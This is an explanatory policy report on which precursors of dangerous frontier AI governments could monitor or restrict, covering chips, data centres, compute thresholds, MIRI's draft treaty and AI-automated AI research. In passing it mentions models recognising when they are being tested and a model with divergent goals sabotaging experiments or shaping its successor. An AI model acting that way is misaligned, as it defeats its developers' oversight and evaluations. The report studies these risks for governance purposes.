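# Regulatory precursors for frontier AI: what to monitor, what to limit and what to deny

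## What a precursor is and what makes one worth regulating

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A few companies build these models. Governments worry that a future model could cause very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside anyone's control, and several have started to write rules for the companies. But a rule has to apply to something specific, and nobody can inspect a dangerous system before it is built.

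A precursor is something that a dangerous AI system requires or develops from, and that a government can observe or control before the system exists. Advanced chips are a precursor, and so is an AI model that can do AI research. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour use the word for whatever is critical to building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. They write for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but they caution that precursors have many other uses, some of them valuable. For example, the chips that could train a dangerous model also run AI services that millions of people use for ordinary questions.

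### How developers make and run a frontier model

A model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, and training sets them. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Post-training then adapts the model to particular work, such as following instructions or writing code. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot replies to a user. Many recent models give better replies when they run for longer.

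Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. Developers house them by the thousand in data centres, industrial buildings with large power supplies and cooling systems. The usual word for this computing power is "compute".

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. The speed of a chip is a separate quantity, the number of operations it performs each second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion half-precision operations a second, so in a week at full speed it performs

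990 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Ten thousand H100s would need about 17 weeks to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and longer in practice, because no training run keeps every chip busy all the time. Researchers also use the H100 as a unit for adding up chips of different kinds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put Nvidia's older A100 at 312 trillion operations a second, which makes it a little under a third of an H100-equivalent.

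A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had one at 10²⁶ FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run and assuming a cheap rental rate.

### Why a government would act before the system exists

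Developers do not know in advance what a model will be able to do. Scaling laws, which are regularities measured across many training runs, let them forecast how well a model will predict text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) observes that these laws forecast particular abilities much less reliably. Some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, although all-or-nothing scoring may account for part of that. Testing the finished model does not fully remove this uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world behaviour, and models now more often recognise when they are being tested.

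By the time tests reveal a danger, it may no longer be easy to intervene. Barnett (2026) makes this argument in *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but running a copy takes only a few. A government therefore has to watch a limited number of very large sites to prevent the training, but every small cluster that could run the finished model to contain it.

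Deleting the model would not be enough, because nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves many copies on different machines because developers save the model at intervals. Once a developer publishes the weights, no one can recall them. Barnett worries most about models that can do AI research, since such a model could develop the methods for a more dangerous successor on only a few chips.

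Product regulation normally restricts harmful uses, and Sastry and colleagues expect AI regulation to do the same. But they add that a model's output can do damage far from where the model is run. A design for a new pathogen, for example, can be sent as a file. A model can also cause serious problems inside the company that made it, before any customer has seen it, and outsiders know very little about such internal use.

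This reasoning applies best to harms that one or a few copies of a model could cause. Serving a popular model to thousands of users takes thousands of chips, so if a harm required many copies working together, authorities could still shut down the large number of chips running them. Barnett also grants that the gap between training and running a model reflects how AI is built today and could narrow.

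Acting early carries risks too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Barnett would resolve it by acting early, arguing that nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. That is a good reason for inexpensive preparations such as tracking chips, but a weaker reason for a costly ban, because it would apply equally in any year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, suggest a narrower test, under which control in advance is appropriate where the harm would be too great for anyone to compensate for afterwards.

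### From the chip factory to the download

An intervention point is the stage or input at which a rule applies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the term for limits within the hardware and for tracing chips from producer to user, but the term fits every stage from the chip factory to the published model.

The sequence starts with chip-making equipment. The most important item is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes it, and developing it took decades and billions of dollars. The chips come next, mostly designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They are easy to track as they leave the factory but harder to track after a few resales. Chips already in use have no sophisticated built-in way to prove where they are, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements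 About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking them by other means now.

Buyers then gather the chips into data centres, where developers carry out training runs. A rule can apply to the data centre, such as a duty to register it, or to the run, such as a duty to report any run above a compute threshold. Draft treaties such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further and prohibit the largest runs.

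Research methods are the least tangible of the candidate precursors, and they matter because they can defeat controls on hardware. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, so regulators have to detect smaller training runs. Distributed training splits the training of one model across several sites, and the part done at each site may look harmless.

The next kind of precursor, after methods, is models that can do AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automated AI R&D means using AI systems instead of people for some or all of these tasks. It ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. By early 2026, AI was generating half of the new code at Google, but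 code is only one part of the work. Chan and colleagues found no single measure that captures the whole, and they propose using more than a dozen together. They leave open whether automation would do good or harm overall, since it could speed up both safety research and the arrival of destructive capabilities.

Released weights come last. Anyone can download them, remove the safeguards with modest effort and run the model unmonitored. Strictly speaking, a released model counts as a precursor when somebody could still modify it into something dangerous or use it to help build something worse, not because it is already dangerous.

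The sequence has a loop in it. Research-automating models produce new methods, and new methods change how many chips the next run needs.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the input to AI that governments can best control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI installations are detectable because they use so much power. Amazon's cloud business announced a system with 20,000 H100s. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, that comes to more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a supply of that size involves permits and construction work. An observer can still miss a site that is underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding a site does not reveal what its computers are doing.

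Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it, and only one customer can use it at a time. It is harder to stop people from using an idea. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and a published AI method would be no easier to restrict.

Chips are quantifiable because a regulator can count them and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Talent is harder to quantify because governments have no good unit for a research team's ability, and citation counts are a poor substitute. Researchers' civil liberties also rightly limit what a state may do to track them.

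Supply is concentrated at several steps. ASML's lithography machine is the clearest example. TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs around 2023. Those figures are old, but in 2026 Barnett still found that a few factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, far above any other input or output. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability. They rate trained models high only on concentrated supply, because few organisations can make frontier models.

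### The comparison with uranium

The same authors compare compute with uranium. Mines and mills turn ore into yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel for a reactor or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and destructive uses. Inspectors have tracked nuclear material for decades with serial numbers, remote monitoring and site visits, and a government could track chips in a similar way. Chips look easier to regulate in one respect, because some steps in their production have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporting countries has between 6 and 59.

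The analogy between chips and uranium fails in several places, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. A chip is more like a centrifuge, because it processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. The same chip can serve chatbot users one day and take part in a forbidden training run the next. Chips also emit no radiation, so inspectors cannot find them with border detectors, one of their best tools. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium. The compute required for a given AI capability also falls as methods improve, while physics fixes the enrichment required for a bomb.

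The most serious difference is that model weights can be copied. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon has often not been enough, because the material is so hard to get. A country or criminal group that downloads published weights can skip the hard part, which is getting the 10,000 chips used to train the model, and needs only the few chips that will run it. Controls on chips are therefore much less effective if nobody controls the weights as well.

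### Warning, errors and lost uses

Sastry and colleagues' four properties concern whether a government can control something, but a regulator needs at least three more tests to judge whether it should.

One consideration is how much warning the precursor gives. New chip-making processes have taken decades to mature, so a country starting to build its own chip industry gives years of notice. A large training run gives a regulator less warning, perhaps some months. Developers plan these runs carefully and, as Heim and Koessler point out, can estimate the compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. For a model that automates research, nobody knows how long it would be before a dangerous successor appeared.

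Precursors can also be judged by how often they raise false alarms or miss real dangers. Training compute indicates risk only indirectly, since more compute correlates with better prediction of the training data, better prediction with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these correlations is perfect, so the error accumulates. A low threshold therefore covers many harmless models, while a high one misses some dangerous ones. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, roughly a hundredth of the compute used for GPT-4. A specialised model with a dangerous skill and the same training compute would fall far below either of the thresholds above, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many models like AlphaFold.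 *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and concludes that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

The last test is what harmless use a restriction would prevent. Older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon, cited by Sastry and colleagues, put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of machine-learning workloads, so a rule that denies someone chips mostly denies them the use of finished models. Leahy and Alfour say that a country banning precursors on its own would give up scientific research, software development and military strength, among other things. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive control of compute can also infringe civil liberties and entrench those who already hold power.

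The table grades each candidate on all seven tests. "Strong" is always the favourable mark. For research methods and research-automating models, the first four marks follow the ratings that Sastry and colleagues give to algorithms and trained models. The other marks are judgements based on the evidence above. For example, chips get only "medium" for detectability because of smuggling and resale.

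| Candidate | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply | Early warning | Few false alarms and misses | Little harmless use lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak | weak |
| AI chips | medium | strong | strong | strong | strong | weak | weak |
| Large data centres | strong | strong | strong | medium | medium | weak | weak |
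| Large training runs | medium | medium | strong | strong | medium | medium | medium |
| Research methods | weak | weak | medium | medium | medium | weak | weak |
| Research-automating models | weak | medium | weak | strong | weak | medium | weak |
| Released weights | weak | weak | weak | weak | weak | medium | medium |

No candidate passes every test. Physical inputs are easy to control and can be spotted well before a dangerous model exists, but they are poor evidence of danger, and nearly everyone else who uses computing needs them too. Models are better evidence because they can be tested, but by the time they exist they are difficult to control. Training runs are the only candidate without a weak mark, which probably explains why so many rules and proposals use them. However, their mark for errors is the most likely to get worse, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute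 needed to train a dangerous model.

Because of this trade-off, Heim and Koessler recommend attaching light, reversible duties to crude signals and keeping burdensome restrictions for more precise ones. Someone who expects the worst outcomes to be irreversible can reasonably reject that rule. If a single miss could be catastrophic and a false alarm would only waste money and time, even a crude signal may justify a hard limit. The proposals disagree about how likely a miss is and how much harm the delay would do.

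## The case for limiting chips and large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds that even a crude signal justifies a hard limit, because failing to catch one dangerous system could kill everyone. In November 2025, four MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta, drafted rules based on that view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on course to learn how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem) before they can build a superintelligence. They would therefore halt advances in general AI capabilities, perhaps for decades, until someone solves that problem.

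The argument for limits requires only a small chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that governments already act against nuclear and other risks hundreds of times less likely. Expert opinion is more divided than this suggests. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure. But even a 1 per cent chance would be well above the risk that nuclear regulators accept.

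The MIRI researchers would prefer to limit models by their abilities, and they propose limiting compute only because nobody can confidently predict abilities before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that tests for dangerous abilities cannot detect kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Under its plan, regulators would lower the compute limit when tests show that a new model matches the previous best with less compute.

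The idea of a worldwide cap is older than MIRI's draft. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a moratorium on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and safety regulation for those above 10²¹, with a yearly review because better methods would make smaller runs dangerous. MIRI used the same 10²⁴ threshold two years later, although by its own estimate of progress, a run of that size had become about nine times as effective by then.

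### What the agreement requires

The agreement prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned must submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors must approve the run in writing. International officials can later ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. Developers can carry out runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone.

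Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they do not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with current methods. That is slightly less compute than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They chose 10²² because models trained at that scale have seemed harmless and a hobbyist would not reach it by accident. They call all these numbers guesses. Officials could make exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

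A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which in the agreement includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using those copies, but it could stop developers from using large amounts of compute to improve them. The same three limits appear in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

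The rules for chips make the limits on training enforceable. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility the government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Both texts give governments 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them into declared sites. The list includes the chips' type, location and serial numbers, and governments update it every 90 days. Owners may not split up a cluster to escape the rule, and a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

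A large private data centre could stay where it is, under the same owner. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud-computing companies already do. Inspectors and instruments at the declared sites would check that the chips are running existing models and not training forbidden ones. If they could not establish this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

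Officials track new chips from the factory until they are installed in a declared site. A factory that officials cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The treaty's council could also cap total production, so that no country builds up a large stock and then leaves the treaty. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members face a presumption of denial.

### Who decides

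The two MIRI texts give these powers to different institutions. The agreement creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Each can veto decisions of the technical body, and any training run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from on-site inspectors from both countries. The treaty draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency. All member states vote on its overall policy, and a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, decides most other matters by majority. A developer may go ahead with a training run if the agency neither answers its request nor asks for more time within 30 days.

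The difference matters most when the United States and China disagree. Under the agreement, their disagreement could stop every run above 10²² FLOP in every member state, whereas the treaty draft would let those runs proceed if the agency did not respond. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Either country could therefore use its veto to keep a threshold too high after training methods had improved.

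Scher and colleagues prefer the small council because a smaller group can change the rules faster, and because they think no agreement can work without the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

### How the limit on runs and the limit on clusters fit together

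The time a training run takes depends on its size, the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, which is the share of their top speed that the run achieves in practice:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

At 40 per cent utilisation an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 1,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

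The same calculation gives the other times in the table.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 23 hours | 97 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 700,000 | 36 seconds | 6 minutes | 1 hour | 4 days |

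The first row shows why MIRI combines a limit on runs with a limit on clusters. Someone using the largest unmonitored cluster would need five years to reach the prohibited level, and by then the chips would be old and the model out of date. Anyone who wanted to reach it much sooner would need hundreds of chips and would have to declare them.

*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts utilisation at 40 to 70 per cent for frontier models, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21 per cent for the main stage of a recent run. Across that range, the 16-chip cluster would take between about three and nine and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume instead that the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100, and achieves 50 per cent utilisation. The cluster then reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.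 Developers cannot get around the rule by using less precise arithmetic, because the agreement counts an 8-bit operation in full.

The limit on post-training fits less well. An unmonitored cluster of 16 chips can reach 10²³ FLOP in six months, or in about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. A patient group could therefore exceed this limit without owning enough chips to be inspected. A lower limit on clusters would help, and the researchers mention 8 H100s as a possibility, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

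The other danger is that many small clusters could work together. If about 60 clusters of 16 chips could train one model as efficiently as a single site, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. The agreement treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to share a workload, however far apart they are, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection.

Very large sites present the opposite problem. They are easy to find but can break the limit quickly. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) calls a cluster of 100,000 GPUs the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, so a government could hardly overlook one. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the capacity of about 700,000 H100s, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A training run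 using the whole site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about an hour.

Under the agreement, inspectors should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. At the largest sites, a run could pass the limit long before they arrived, so the rule depends on continuous monitoring. If a government expelled the inspectors and started a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the other members would have about four days to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the chips shortens the warning. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against scrapping the chips because they think monitoring can work and because the chips are useful for running existing models.

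### The limits beside today's models

The prohibition would affect far more than the next generation of models. The table compares the 10²⁴ limit with some existing models. The figures for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 is MIRI's.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
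| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | about 10²⁵ | about 10 |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | about 3 |

The estimates for the two Kimi models, which come from the Chinese company Moonshot, use a common rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations for each token, a short piece of text, and each active parameter, meaning each weight that the model uses to process that token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so

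6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card. If it was trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, its training took about 10²⁵ FLOP.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Later runs may well be larger, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 and several leading developers publish too little for a direct estimate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts frontier runs in 2026 at roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. A frontier developer would have to reduce its largest runs by a factor of several hundred.

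Smaller projects would have to stop as well. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the South Korean government supports as part of its effort to build a national AI industry. Its developers planned to use 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would have passed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four weeks. *Thomson* (2026) describes further training of existing models, with totals of 1.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Both totals exceed MIRI's limit on post-training, though they are far below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer might avoid MIRI's limit by counting each stage as a separate run, because the agreement's definition of a training run leaves unclear whether successive stages are added together.

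MIRI expects nearly all states to follow the United States and China in joining once they understand the risk. But a country like South Korea would have to give up a project it launched to reduce its dependence on those two countries, and it would have no seat on the council at first.

### Why Barnett would act before training

Barnett, one of the four MIRI researchers, rejects the alternative of letting developers train large models and then locking up or deleting any that turn out to be dangerous. Barnett's reasons are that a finished model runs on only a few chips and that nobody can prove it has been deleted.

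A tamper-proof log of every training step would not prove that nobody had copied the model's weights, because someone might still extract them by measuring signals that leak from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer would find this easier than any outsider because it has the machines. Barnett concludes that once a dangerous model exists, other states would want to monitor what its developer runs from then on, but that this monitoring might come too late if someone had already moved a copy elsewhere.

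Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. The paper identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades how reversible each one is. The five that are almost impossible to reverse all concern new methods or dangerous models, while losing track of chips is only difficult to reverse. If those grades are right, a government that is unsure when to act should act before a dangerous model exists.

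Kimi K3, one of the largest open models in the world, probably took thousands of chips to train, but it would fit on a cluster that the agreement leaves unmonitored. Kimi (2026) recommends running it on 64 or more chips, but that is for serving users efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than the memory of sixteen H100s. Seven of Nvidia's newer B300s have about 2 terabytes, and by half-precision speed they count as just under 16 H100-equivalents, few enough to go unmonitored.

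The cluster limit has this gap because it is based on computing speed, which matters most for training, but memory determines whether a model fits. Barnett mentions a memory limit for unmonitored clusters as a possible way to address distributed training, and it would also help close this gap.

The argument about deletion is strongest for rival states, which need high certainty about each other. A regulator that deals only with companies in its own country can search offices, question employees and prosecute people who lie, so it may not need proof. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to governments that will settle for considerably lower assurance.

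### Why the agreement restricts research as well

Algorithmic progress would soon undermine limits on compute alone. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run with 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want any government to monitor home computers.

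Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to around two years of average progress. A similar discovery after the treaty takes effect could make the limits obsolete before the members can change them. A completely different approach to AI might not need large numbers of chips at all.

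The agreement would restrict research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for training across scattered sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips and more efficient chip designs. An international office would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Governments would also have to ban funding, teaching and publishing on the banned topics. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so a run that used a new technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

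Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The earlier *Tentative Draft of a Treaty* is stricter, restricting any improvement in the methods behind frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

Restricting research is probably the hardest part of the agreement to carry out, since ideas are much harder to contain than chips. MIRI's researchers point out that only a small group of people, likely in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They also cite precedents, including the 1946 US law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the US export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996. The encryption precedent is less encouraging, because the government failed to keep the RSA algorithm from spreading. The researchers acknowledge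 that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

A limit on human researchers also does little if AI can do the research. The agreement lets people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That assumption is now weaker. Kimi reports that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of its team's work on kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run a model. This is only one part of AI research, but a treaty signed now would let people keep using that model.

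### What the researchers concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, the world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, potentially for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. They also describe restrictions on research as "controversial and normally a bad idea". They do not think governments are ready to sign, so they propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

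They also concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track scientists. They answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might leave as few as one to ten people with unrivalled power. This argument holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a treaty. If it is far off, or if current methods cannot produce it, the surveillance would risk abuse for very little benefit.

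The length of the halt depends on a similar judgement. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be long enough to solve alignment. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do the safety research. The MIRI researchers call this a gamble, because the systems would have to be trustworthy before anyone knew how to make them so. Someone who thinks this could work has much less reason to accept a halt of decades.

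One can accept most of the argument for acting early and still reject the ban. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. These measures would not stop anyone from training a model, but they would be much less burdensome than a ban and would keep a limit on training possible for governments that are not yet convinced they need one.

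## The case for limiting AI research done by AI

A limit on large training runs does not stop a company from using the models it already has to do AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses its proposals on this use. Its members favour pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. They would limit the share of its computing power that a company may use for research, and make the company wait before using its newest model in that research.

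### How AI research can speed itself up

A company could set thousands of copies of its best model to work on one problem, such as how to choose training data. The copies would suggest ideas, write the code and run small experiments, and the company would build whatever worked into its next model. That model would be a better researcher or cheaper to run, so the same chips could support more or better researchers, which would then look for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues point out that the copies can work around the clock and much faster than people, as long as there are chips to run them.

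This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. If each round of improvement comes sooner than the last, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which AI might quickly go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them.

Whether the rounds get shorter depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose one round doubles the speed of research. The next improvement of the same size will arrive sooner than the last if it takes less than twice as much work, and later if it takes more. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence for a runaway loop as limited, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

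Very little of this requires a large training run. Running the copies is inference, and most experiments are small. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 10²² FLOP in about seven hours, so in a year they could run more than 1,200 experiments of that size. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a developer could keep each experiment just below 10²² FLOP and report none of them. Only MIRI's separate ban on research would cover such work.

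Automated research also weakens every other control. Compute thresholds, for example, go out of date sooner when methods improve faster. Legislatures and courts have less time to respond to each new model, because their work does not speed up when AI research does.

People may also lose track of what their own company is doing. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers produce more code and decisions to check, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes. A model whose goals differ from its developer's could sabotage experiments or shape its successor to serve those goals.

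Automation could narrow the gap instead. AI agents leave much fuller records than human researchers do, and a company can monitor the agents constantly, which few human employees would accept. But the company has to use the time it saves for checking, and competition gives it a reason to use that time for building the next model.

### How far automation has gone

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who led the work, not how much faster it went. If Claude's share had taken people no time, they would have finished in 74 per cent of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The real speed-up could be lower, because people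 have to supervise Claude, or higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

The amount of code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If writing code had been half of a researcher's job and the other half took as long as before, the researcher would get through the whole job about 1.8 times as fast:

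1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8.

At METR, an independent nonprofit that tests frontier models, Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models instead, and all gave more than 2. These models assume the new code is as good and concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. In any case, the slowest step soon limits the overall pace. By June 2026, that step at Anthropic was human review of Claude's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

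Surveying staff is even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's employee survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The survey's problems included its sample size, its framing and insufficiently detailed questions. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between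 March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

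Faster progress does not prove that AI caused it. METR guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called its guess substantially uncertain and thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Epoch AI found faster progress in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A change like that can speed up progress even if people do all the research. But reasoning models explain less of METR's result, because they first appeared in 2024, well before the speed-up at Anthropic.

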